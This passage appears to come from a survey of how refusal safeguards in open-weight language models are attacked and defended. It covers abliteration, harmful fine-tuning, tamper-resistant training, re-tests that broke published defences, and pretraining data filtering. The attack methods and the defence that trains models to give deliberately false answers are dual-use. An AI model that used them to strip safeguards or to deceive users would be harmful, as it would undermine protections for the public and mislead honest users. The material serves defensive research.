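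The decoy results in the last two columns come from different versions of the defence. For the repeated attack, Muhamed and colleagues divided the decoy neurons into eight groups that respond to slightly different signals. This protects better against the deletion of many directions but worse against a single deletion, because it spreads the decoy's strength. With only one group, removing 16 directions at once raised the attack's success rate from 4% to 39%. The researchers also tried to undo their defence by finding and disabling the decoy neurons, but this restored only some of the harmful answers.

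ReFAT did worse in this comparison than in its designers' own tests, where the defended Llama answered 97.6% of harmless questions, against 60.4% here. Its conversation score also fell to 2.5 out of 10 after the first round of deletion, so it probably gave fewer harmful answers partly because it no longer wrote sensible ones.

*INSEP* reports a larger comparison of seven defences against five attacks on eight models. ReFAT averaged a harm score of 0.59, worse than the 0.50 for models with no defence. Refusal aliases scored 0.16, but only about half of Qwen2.5-7B's replies addressed the question with that defence. *INSEP* had the lowest harm score, 0.08, and kept almost all of the models' general ability, but it made Phi-4 refuse noticeably more harmless requests.

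This ranking probably favours *INSEP*, which trained the other methods with their published default settings, often on models those methods had not been tuned for. The prompts used to measure the refusal direction also overlapped heavily with the training prompts, although the defence held on one model with a separate set. Searching over the last five token positions, instead of only the last, raised the worst harm score for the smallest Llama to 0.33. Training the defence on all five positions lowered it to 0.13 but took more than three times as many steps.

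None of the groups above tested arbitrary-rank ablation. Young warns that defences built around estimating the refusal direction may be less useful against edits like this, which do not use a direction. The warning seems reasonable, since arbitrary-rank ablation removed most of the refusals that direction-based edits had left in Olmo 3.1. A decoy might not help at all, because the fitting procedure would work against both the decoy and the real signal.

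Fine-tuning is the more basic problem. The *INSEP* researchers fine-tuned the defended versions of Llama-3.2-1B on harmful data for 100 steps and compared the result with the most successful of their direction-based edits:

| Harm score, 0 to 1 | Worst direction-based edit | After 100 steps of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| ReFAT (Yu and colleagues) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Refusal aliases (Truong) | 0.53 | 0.72 |
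| *INSEP* | 0.15 | 0.72 |

After fine-tuning, every defence scored within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four of the seven scored above it. Even abliteration-resistant tuning, which held the score to 0.05 against the edits, reached 0.76. The researchers left fine-tuning out of their main comparison because it "fails to differentiate defenses". That is a fair reason to omit it from a ranking, but this result may be the most important in the paper for a developer deciding whether to publish a model.

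Muhamed and colleagues defend a narrower aim. They exclude fine-tuning from their threat model because most people who remove refusals use ready-made editing tools. A defence that breaks those tools could reduce the number of edited models even if it never stops a determined person. Whether it does depends on how many people would switch to fine-tuning and how soon someone updates the tools. Once one person publishes an edited copy, others can download it.

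### False answers in place of refusals

*Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defence that, in Young's summary, lets attackers remove a model's refusals but makes most of its answers to hazardous requests false. These false answers look like competent instructions but contain a mistake that makes them fail.

To build the training data, the researchers collect dangerous how-to requests from public safety tests and keep only those that the original model refuses every time, which is 73% to 99% of them, depending on the model. They then get real harmful answers from a version of the model that complies, and a judge discards any that are not technically competent. They pair each remaining answer with a false counterpart that has the same tone, format and length and no disclaimers, but gets one essential element wrong, such as a quantity, a temperature or the order of the steps. Between 91% and 100%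 of the counterparts passed the researchers' checks.

The false value, such as a wrong oven temperature, is the same each time so that comparing answers doesn't reveal the error. If the model instead falsified one of a procedure's ten elements at random in each answer, each element would be right in nine answers out of ten, and someone could recover the whole procedure by comparing a few of them.

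This design also leaves nine of the ten elements correct. A person with some training might notice the mistake, or look up the doubtful step elsewhere, and use the rest. The defence still has some value because it should work best against people who cannot check an answer, and they would gain most from a capable model.

The most serious objection is that the false answers will also deceive some honest users. Unlike a refusal, a confident false answer gives them no reason to look elsewhere. People also remove refusals for legitimate reasons, as Li and colleagues' work on repairing security flaws shows. If a school technician asked an edited model how to store two chemicals safely and the model treated the question as hazardous, a wrong temperature in the answer could injure someone. Training only on requests that the model always refuses reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because models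 refuse some harmless requests too, and behavior learned on one set of requests tends to spread to similar ones.

The deception also has to go unnoticed to have its full effect, because someone who suspects a false answer can check it against a textbook or another model. Announcing the defence still seems better than keeping it secret, because it warns honest users. Attackers would also know to check, but having to verify every step of an answer before relying on it might deter some of them.

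False answers also make edited models harder to evaluate. The graded score of Souly and colleagues rewards specific and convincing answers, so a well-made false answer can score highly. A tester who relied on this score would conclude that the defence had failed. One who knew about the defence might overrate it by assuming the answers were wrong without checking them, which takes an expert in the subject. The real answers in the training data came from the model's own knowledge, and if the training only hides that knowledge, as safety training usually does, further fine-tuning could bring it back.

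## Training models to withstand fine-tuning

A hundred steps of fine-tuning undid every defence in the *INSEP* comparison, including those that had held up well against abliteration. Researchers also train models to resist fine-tuning itself. They aim to publish weights that everyone else can still adapt to their own work but that an attacker with a limited budget cannot turn to harmful use.

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) set four conditions for a successful defence. An attack should need as many training steps as possible before it works. The defended model should be about as good at harmless tasks as the original. The defence should hold against harmful examples that the developer never saw, since the attacker chooses the data. And the model should still learn harmless tasks about as quickly as an undefended one. A developer could meet the first condition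 alone by overwriting the weights with random numbers, but the model would then be useless for harmless tasks too.

The definition of tamper resistance includes the attacker's budget because no safeguard can stop someone who can pretrain a model from scratch. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes an attacker who will not spend a significant fraction of the pretraining cost. Its test attacks last 500 fine-tuning steps by default.

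### Training against a simulated attacker

Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts by giving the model an ordinary safeguard. In the main experiments, on Llama-3-8B, this safeguard scrambles the model's activations on texts from a dangerous field, so that the model appears not to know the subject. Fine-tuning would quickly reverse this on its own, so TAR hardens it with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. In the outer loop, it measures how far the attack succeeded and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. It makes 750 such adjustments, minimising

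$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

θ stands for the weights to be released and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. *L*_TR is low when the attack has failed, and 𝔼 averages over the different attacks in the training set. *L*_retain keeps the model useful. It is the ordinary loss on harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's residual stream on that text and the residual stream before the hardening began. The two λs set how much each loss counts. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised λ_TR from 1 to 4, accuracy on dangerous biology after the attacks fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, but general accuracy also fell, from 62.5% to 54.7%.

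An invented model with a single weight shows how the loops work together. The model is safe when the weight is 5, and the attack always lowers the weight by 2. If the model is released at 5, it ends up at 3. The program computes that the weight after the attack should be higher, and raises the starting weight a little, to 5.4. It repeats this until the starting weight is 7, so that the attack lowers it to 5. The retain term has to ensure that the model still works at 7. But an attack twice as long would lower the weight by 4, to 3 again. In a real model, the path of the attack also depends on where it starts. Tamirisa and colleagues leave this dependence out of the gradient, as the example does, because calculating it exactly would take too much computation.

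In TAR, *L*_TR is lowest when the attacked model gives every possible next token the same probability. For Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the attacker's loss would then be ln 128,000, or about 11.8. In one test attack of 1,000 steps, the loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,100 for the right token. Training the model to make the attacker's loss as high as possible worked less well, because it made the loss rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack but left it low at later ones.

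The table shows results on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking, and on the MMLU subjects outside the protected field. Random guessing scores 25%.

| Correct answers, % | WMDP, original | WMDP, TAR | WMDP, TAR after attacks | MMLU, original | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
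| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The third column is an average over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject. An earlier method, RMU, had cut the biology score to 31.2%, but the same attacks brought it back to 64.9%. TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training on economics texts raised the biology-protected model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP score only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, honest users have to keep texts on the protected subject out of their data, because training on them can ruin the model for other work too.

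In one of their smaller experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues left a particular kind of attack out of the inner loop, and that attack restored the biology score to 58.7%. When they included it, the score stayed at 29.7%. This is evidence, as they say, that developers can patch weaknesses, but developers can patch only the attacks that somebody has thought of, and only before release.

TAR also has a version for refusals, which uses a preference loss as *L*_TR, but it was much less effective. Averaged over five fine-tuning attacks, HarmBench jailbreaks succeeded 72.5% of the time against the original Llama 3 and 63.9% against the defended one (the paper's text gives 61.7%). The defended model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

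### Noise and self-destruction

TAR leaves open how the model comes to resist. Rosati and colleagues have a more specific plan, which is to remove the information that an attacker's training would build on. They minimise

$$L = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

where ℓ_stability is the ordinary loss on harmless text and ℓ_ascent is the loss on harmful answers. The minus sign means that training raises the loss on harmful answers and so makes them less likely. The noise term measures how much the activations on harmful text differ from random noise, layer by layer. Without it, training mostly changed the last layers and left the information in the earlier ones.

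Six attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, each using 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples, raised the undefended model's harmfulness score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the defended model's score stayed at or below 0.13. The defended model's scores on seven general tests changed by at most 0.02, and it learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did. The defence training had to change the early layers to work, because when the researchers kept the first ten layers fixed, a light attack raised the harmfulness score to 0.73.

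Their third condition, that the defence should hold against unseen examples, proved hardest to meet. The defence protected against kinds of harm that the researchers had left out, such as violent crime, but those examples came from the same dataset as the rest. Harmful questions from another dataset could break it, as could higher learning rates and more data. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is a serious limit because attackers can use a different dataset from the developer's.

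Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, build on an idea from 2023, which was to find weights from which harmful fine-tuning is difficult but harmless fine-tuning still works. They go further and try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Their method, SEAM, adds the following term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{sd}} = \cos(g_{\text{harm}},\, g_{\text{safe}})$$

The vectors *g*_harm and *g*_safe are the gradients of the loss on harmful and harmless data. A small training step of size η on harmful data changes the loss on harmless data by about −η *g*_harm · *g*_safe. If both gradients have length 1, η is 0.1 and their cosine is 0.2, the attacker's step lowers the loss on harmless data by 0.02, so the model gets slightly better at ordinary work. If SEAM has pushed the cosine to −0.8, the same step raises that loss by 0.08. A second term in SEAM's training loss makes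 harmful answers less likely to begin with, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. A third term trains the model to refuse.

According to Wang and colleagues, light attacks leave a defended model nearly harmless, and heavy ones make its general ability collapse. But the term controls the gradients only at the released weights, and both gradients change as training moves the model away from those weights. The attacker also still has the original download after a collapse, so they lose only some computing time and can start again with other settings.

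### Repeating the published attacks

In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues tested the first two of these defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, attacking models that the defences' designers had released. For representation noising, they kept the original code, data and settings but shuffled the harmful examples, which the original tests had presented in a fixed order, and ran each attack five times. At the two higher of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended model after an attack.

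TAR did no better. The TAR paper had reported that two of three attacks on the biology model failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP score to about 45%. When each attack was repeated five times, the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the score of the original Llama 3.

An attacker needs only one successful run, and each run costs little. If an attack works 30% of the time, someone who tries it once will probably conclude that the defence holds, but five attempts have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of breaking it at least once.

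Small changes to the training configuration made attacks on TAR more reliable, as did using standard training software instead of the designers' own. Qi and colleagues traced part of TAR's protection to instability in the first few steps of an attack, and routine adjustments can prevent that instability. This safeguard is much weaker than removing the knowledge from the model.

Tamirisa and colleagues investigated and found that a fault in a software library had overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks had used only data orders already used in the defence's training. After correcting the fault, they confirmed that results vary between runs at 1,000 steps, but report that the protection is consistent at 500. Qi and colleagues had examined an earlier version of the paper, which claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The revised version, which is the source of the scores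 in the table above, claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

Averaging results across attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. LoRA fine-tuning largely broke TAR, as TAR's designers had reported, but it accounted for only 2 of the 28 attacks in their original average. If 26 attacks left a model at the guessing level of 25% and two brought it to 65%, the average would be 27.9%, which looks like success even though an attacker could simply use one of the two that worked.

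Qi and colleagues also ran more tests of ordinary ability. The biology-protected model's score had fallen from 74.4% to 4.8% on GSM8K and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test. It often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It also helped more often with other kinds of harm, answering 18.8% of one set of harmful requests, up from 4.3%. The original paper had mainly used MMLU to measure general ability, and on that test the model lost only about 11 points.

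Their last finding is that the defences can leave the model's knowledge in place. Fine-tuning on unrelated data could not bring back knowledge that had really been removed, yet the TAR model's biology score largely recovered after training on the data that TAR's designers had chosen as safe to keep. Representation noising also gave way after training on 100 harmless examples. Rosati and colleagues had reported that their defence withstood similar data, so the outcome again seems to depend on details of the test, but one clear recovery is enough to show that the information was still there.

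### Searching for the strongest attack

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) replaced short lists of attacks with a systematic search. It tested 21 open-weight models, mostly with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, against nine kinds of tampering. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth altered the model's internal representations while it ran. For each pairing of model and attack, a program tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that limit, the search could select a badly damaged model. The version of Qwen3-8B rated most harmful scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, and would probably have been little help to a criminal.

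Under at least one attack, each of the 21 models scored 0.74 or higher on Souly and colleagues' graded scale from 0 to 1. Five of them were defended versions of Llama-3-8B. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original. Answers in the wrong format accounted for eight points of that loss. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as easy to change.

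Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. On the two chat models, four of the defences changed the average score after malicious attacks by at most 0.04 compared with no defence. Two others destroyed most of Llama's general ability without preventing harm. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Defences worked better against a weaker version of the attack, limited to 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. The Booster defence, with settings chosen for this attack, cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, though only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. At full strength, the same attack raised every defended model's score to 0.82 or more. The weaker attack's data resembles a careless user's mistake more than a deliberate attack, so such a defence might be useful to people who remove refusals by accident, as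 long as nobody advertises it as protection against malice.

If defences fail because the simulated attacks are too short, as in the one-weight example, longer ones should help. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests this with a method called PATCHER. It simulates a long attack, records the total change δ that the attack made to the weights, and then reuses δ for many training steps, which keeps the cost down. The loss is

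$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

so the model learns to give safe answers both as released and after the attack. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights of defended Qwen2.5-1.5B models on three harmful datasets and counted harmful answers to AdvBench:

| Harmful answers, % | Attack dataset 1 | Attack dataset 2 | Attack dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
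| Ordinary supervised training | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

PATCHER did best on every dataset, and TAR did worse than no special defence. But the paper's headline figure for AdvBench, a 67.5% reduction compared with the next best method, comes from the first dataset. The reduction is about 6% on the third dataset (last column), which is the result that matters because the attacker picks the dataset.

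### Attacks that need no training

All these defences assume that an attacker will fine-tune. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried abliteration instead, along with supplying the first few words of a compliant answer. They trained TAR and SEAM versions of Llama-3.1-8B and had a judge model count harmful answers to two sets of requests:

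| Harmful answers, % | No attack | Supplied opening | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, undefended | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| AdvBench, undefended | 5 | 10 | 97 |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 |

SEAM offers almost no protection against abliteration. Its design would suggest this, because the defence relies on the gradients used in fine-tuning, and abliteration edits the weights without following gradients. TAR held up better, perhaps partly because it had damaged the model. The TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the undefended Llama and 63.0% for the SEAM model.

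The last column overstates what a single edit can do, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 edits and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. They also tested one edit, chosen in advance, on separate requests. On BeaverTails, it produced harmful answers 58% of the time from SEAM and 6% from TAR. On AdvBench, the figures were 84% and 30%. TAR's resistance is uncertain because the paper gives both 33% and 77% for the full search on HarmBench. Kuo and colleagues also trained TAR with shorter simulated attacks than its designers had used, so a version trained with longer ones might do better.

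*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also argues that tamper resistance should cover more than robustness to fine-tuning, because users can manipulate prompts or internal representations with far less effort.

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which has the same structure as TAR but simulates a different attack. At each training step, the program measures a refusal direction at every layer and finds the layer where deleting it makes harmful answers most likely. It then computes what change to the edited weights would make those answers less likely, and applies that change to the original weights. An ordinary loss on refusals keeps the unedited model refusing.

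On Gemma-3-1B, ART cut harmful answers after abliteration from 93% to 49%. Adding it to SEAM cut them from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR cut them from 76% to 55%. The undefended model refused none of the harmless instructions in the test, while the model with ART refused 11%. On Llama-3.1-8B, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration by 34 percentage points but did nothing against fine-tuning, as *INSEP* also found. With TAR and ART combined, the model still gave harmful answers 43% of the time after fine-tuning and 67% after abliteration. Combining defences helps, but each one protects against roughly the attack its designers simulated, and an attacker can choose any attack.

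### What a higher cost is worth

A fine-tuning attack can fail because of a bad random seed, a poor learning rate or the wrong data, so one failed attack doesn't show that a defence works. Qi and colleagues compare this problem with research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. After a decade of that research, slightly adapted attacks still regularly break defences published at leading conferences.

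The developers of these defences reply that they never promised an unbreakable model. Tamirisa and colleagues write that tamper resistance increases the initial effort an attack requires, that attackers can eventually get around it, and that it should supplement other measures. This position is reasonable, because many people who would remove refusals if it took ten minutes would not spend a month on it. Qi and colleagues agree that a defence may be useful against weaker threats, provided that its designers specify which ones.

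Tamper resistance raises the cost of removing safeguards, but it is unclear by how much. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on one fairly small model cost about $200. At that rate, the 500 steps of Tamirisa and colleagues' standard attack would cost $10. The attack might cost $500 on a model fifty times as large, if the number of steps stayed the same. Nobody seems to know whether it would, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with model size. The comparison with locks also has a limit, because once someone publishes a copy without the safeguard, everyone can use it.

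There may also be a limit to how much this approach can achieve. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), a theoretical paper led by Rosati, sets out fundamental limits on defences that work by slowing the attacker's training. It points researchers towards cryptographic methods and changes to model architecture.

### What a credible claim must state

Qi and colleagues use safe ratings as a model. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers understand that someone could still open it.

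A developer who claims that a model resists tampering should specify which kinds of tampering the claim covers, including whether it covers LoRA, full fine-tuning, abliteration and supplied openings. The developer should also state the attacker's budget in steps, data and money, and how many configurations and random seeds the testers tried. The main result should be the worst case, though the developer can add the average. The testers should have designed some of the attacks against this particular defence. The developer should also report how much the defence reduced the model's general ability, and whether honest users can still fine-tune the model. An invented example might read: "In 400 fine-tuning runs of up to 1,000 steps, with and without LoRA, on six datasets, the most harmful usable model scored 0.3. We did not test weight edits. The defence lowered the model's mathematics score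 by four points."

Testing a safeguard at a single fine-tuning budget, such as 1,000 steps, can't distinguish one that fails at step 1,100 from one that lasts to step 50,000. *TamperTest* instead measures the model throughout the attack and combines the results into one number, the tamper resistance integral.

Results also depend on who does the testing. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that research on these defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other groups tested the defences, the best lasted several hundred steps.

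## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers who filter pretraining data delete texts on a dangerous subject before pretraining, so that the model never learns what they contain. Tamper-resistant training, by contrast, starts with a model that has already learned the dangerous material and is meant to keep people from accessing it. Someone who removes the refusals from a filtered model gets one that complies with dangerous requests but lacks the knowledge to answer them, and has to train it on the subject first.

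### Filtering out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary text and the others on the same text after removing documents on biology relevant to weapons.

Their filter has two stages. The first is a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from about 15,000 research papers on hazardous subjects. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. This simple word search takes little computation, and it cleared about 92% of the 410 million pretraining documents. In one test, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The second stage is therefore a small classifier that scores the flagged documents, and the filter deletes only those that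 score above a threshold. Building both stages and running them on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training a model.

Training had two phases, 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens with more science and instructions. O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter deleted every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. The weaker filter added the classifier in the second phase, which reduced deletions to 5.0% of documents.

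O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, after finding that it was easy to score well on the test without that knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, and three other language models all got nearly a third of the questions right without seeing the question text. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions. They also ran a harder version in which the model does not see the four options together. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

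| Correct answers, % | Unfiltered | Stronger filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. General ability hardly changed, though the stronger filter may have slightly lowered MMLU scores.

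The comparison's weakness is that even the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge. Corrected for guessing, it answered about 24% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 14% and 12% for the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the full test, on which the largest Llama 3 model scores about 85%. A model that capable has far more hazardous knowledge to lose, and may be better at piecing it together from whatever the filter misses.

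### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on papers of the kind the filter removes, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores for hazardous knowledge, which is good evidence that the knowledge was missing. The same fine-tuning quickly undid Circuit Breakers, the strongest of the older defences the team tried, and TAR failed a similar test.

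Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these 10,000-step attacks takes about $50 of processor time, and that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect the data to be the main obstacle, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That sum includes expert-written questions as well as texts, so it is an imperfect guide to an attacker's costs.

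Maiwald and colleagues tested a case where the removed data is easy to get. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, and left out viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins and hardly affected predictions about others. The effect grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins as they got larger. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. These tests measure prediction, and nobody has established how such scores relate to the ability to cause harm. Still, the result suggests that filtering gives little protection by itself when the removed data is public and well organised.

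An attacker may not need to train the model, because the prompt can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did badly without the abstract but well with it, because they could still use information that was missing from their training data. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model made it fail even with the abstract. When the researchers fine-tuned that model and also supplied the abstract, the combined defence failed.

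Some researchers argue that giving a filtered model a search tool adds limited danger, since anyone who can do that could also search directly. That is true of people who can follow the papers they find, but the argument is weakest for beginners, who might gain the most from a model that explains those papers.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the second phase of training. They had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with either subtle or obvious errors. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised scores on the tests of hazardous knowledge. They suspect that the biology-like text taught the models to guess better on those tests. The *Fool's Gold* defence applies a similar idea to models that have already been trained.

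### Filtering individual words

Deleting whole documents is imprecise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that only about 23% of documents in a set of educational web text contained no medical words. The paper's document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical passages in the documents it keeps.

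Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. In the simpler of their two methods, the training loss becomes

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where *m*ₜ is 0 if a classifier labels token *t* as medical and 1 otherwise. Suppose an article about a greenhouse mentions an outbreak of food poisoning. The model still learns from the sentences on saving water, but the words about bacteria add nothing to the loss, so training does not make the model better at predicting them. The model can still read those words as context for later ones. The stricter method prevents this too, by replacing each medical token with a placeholder.

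With the stricter method, a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores outside biology and medicine stayed about the same.

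Filtering also works better when it starts early in training. In models with up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. A developer who filtered only the last, high-quality part of the data to save effort would lose most of the benefit.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting more text, since a strict threshold catches most of the medical material even with a poor classifier. Deleting more text also reduces the model's general ability, though larger models can make up some of the loss by learning more from the text that remains.

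Filtering a subject out of the training data can make a model better at learning to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, the model trained with the stricter token filter refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. The researchers suggest that a token-filtered model learns to refuse more easily because it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The token-filtered model could not separate branches of medicine as well as the unfiltered model could, so this approach probably wouldn't work for a rule that allows some medical questions and forbids others.

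A newer method also trains the model against the deleted texts. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made a sample of the removed documents less likely. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. For comparison, they used RMU, the older method for suppressing knowledge after pretraining.

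| Fine-tuning tokens to recover, millions | 113M model | 521M model | 1,030M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression raised the number of tokens needed to recover the knowledge about twentyfold, from 0.10 million (roughly one novel) to 2.09 million (roughly twenty novels). The increase was greater in larger models. Suppression also made the models worse at biology, and it harmed their performance in medicine more. Glarou and Jaggi themselves call these token budgets small.

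The difference from the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* is partly due to how recovery was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its style and vocabulary, which takes far less training text than learning the facts. On medical questions, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models were still behind the document-filtered ones at the end of a much longer attack. A claim about how long filtering lasts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker has to recover.

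It is also unclear how much fine-tuning much larger models would need to recover the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The study designs may explain part of this difference. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so the same amount of fine-tuning would be a smaller share of a larger model's pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining text.

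### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

*Safety Pretraining* also changes the pretraining data, but to shape how the model behaves. The researchers scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They rewrote moderately harmful text as explanations with context, such as a parent answering a child's question about a photograph of a lynching. They turned the worst material into dialogues where an assistant refuses, and then into moral lessons written like ordinary web pages. They also inserted a special marker at random points in harmful passages so that the model would learn to associate it with harm.

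They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures and gave all of them ordinary safety training afterwards. At that point nearly all the models refused harmful requests. The differences appeared only after harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics:

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks, % |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only text scored 0 for harm | 43.8 |
| With rewritten harmful text added | 33.6 |
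| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1 |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0 |

Adding the markers lowered the rate to about 8%. The researchers also discard continuations likely to lead to a marker while the model is writing. Someone running a downloaded copy can switch that step off.

Deleting the harmful text made the model slightly less safe, which seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two studies tried to remove different things, knowledge in one case and behaviour in the other. Facts about a specialised subject are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents cannot state them. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can pick up the tendency from almost any text. It may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. When O'Brien and colleagues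 attacked models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

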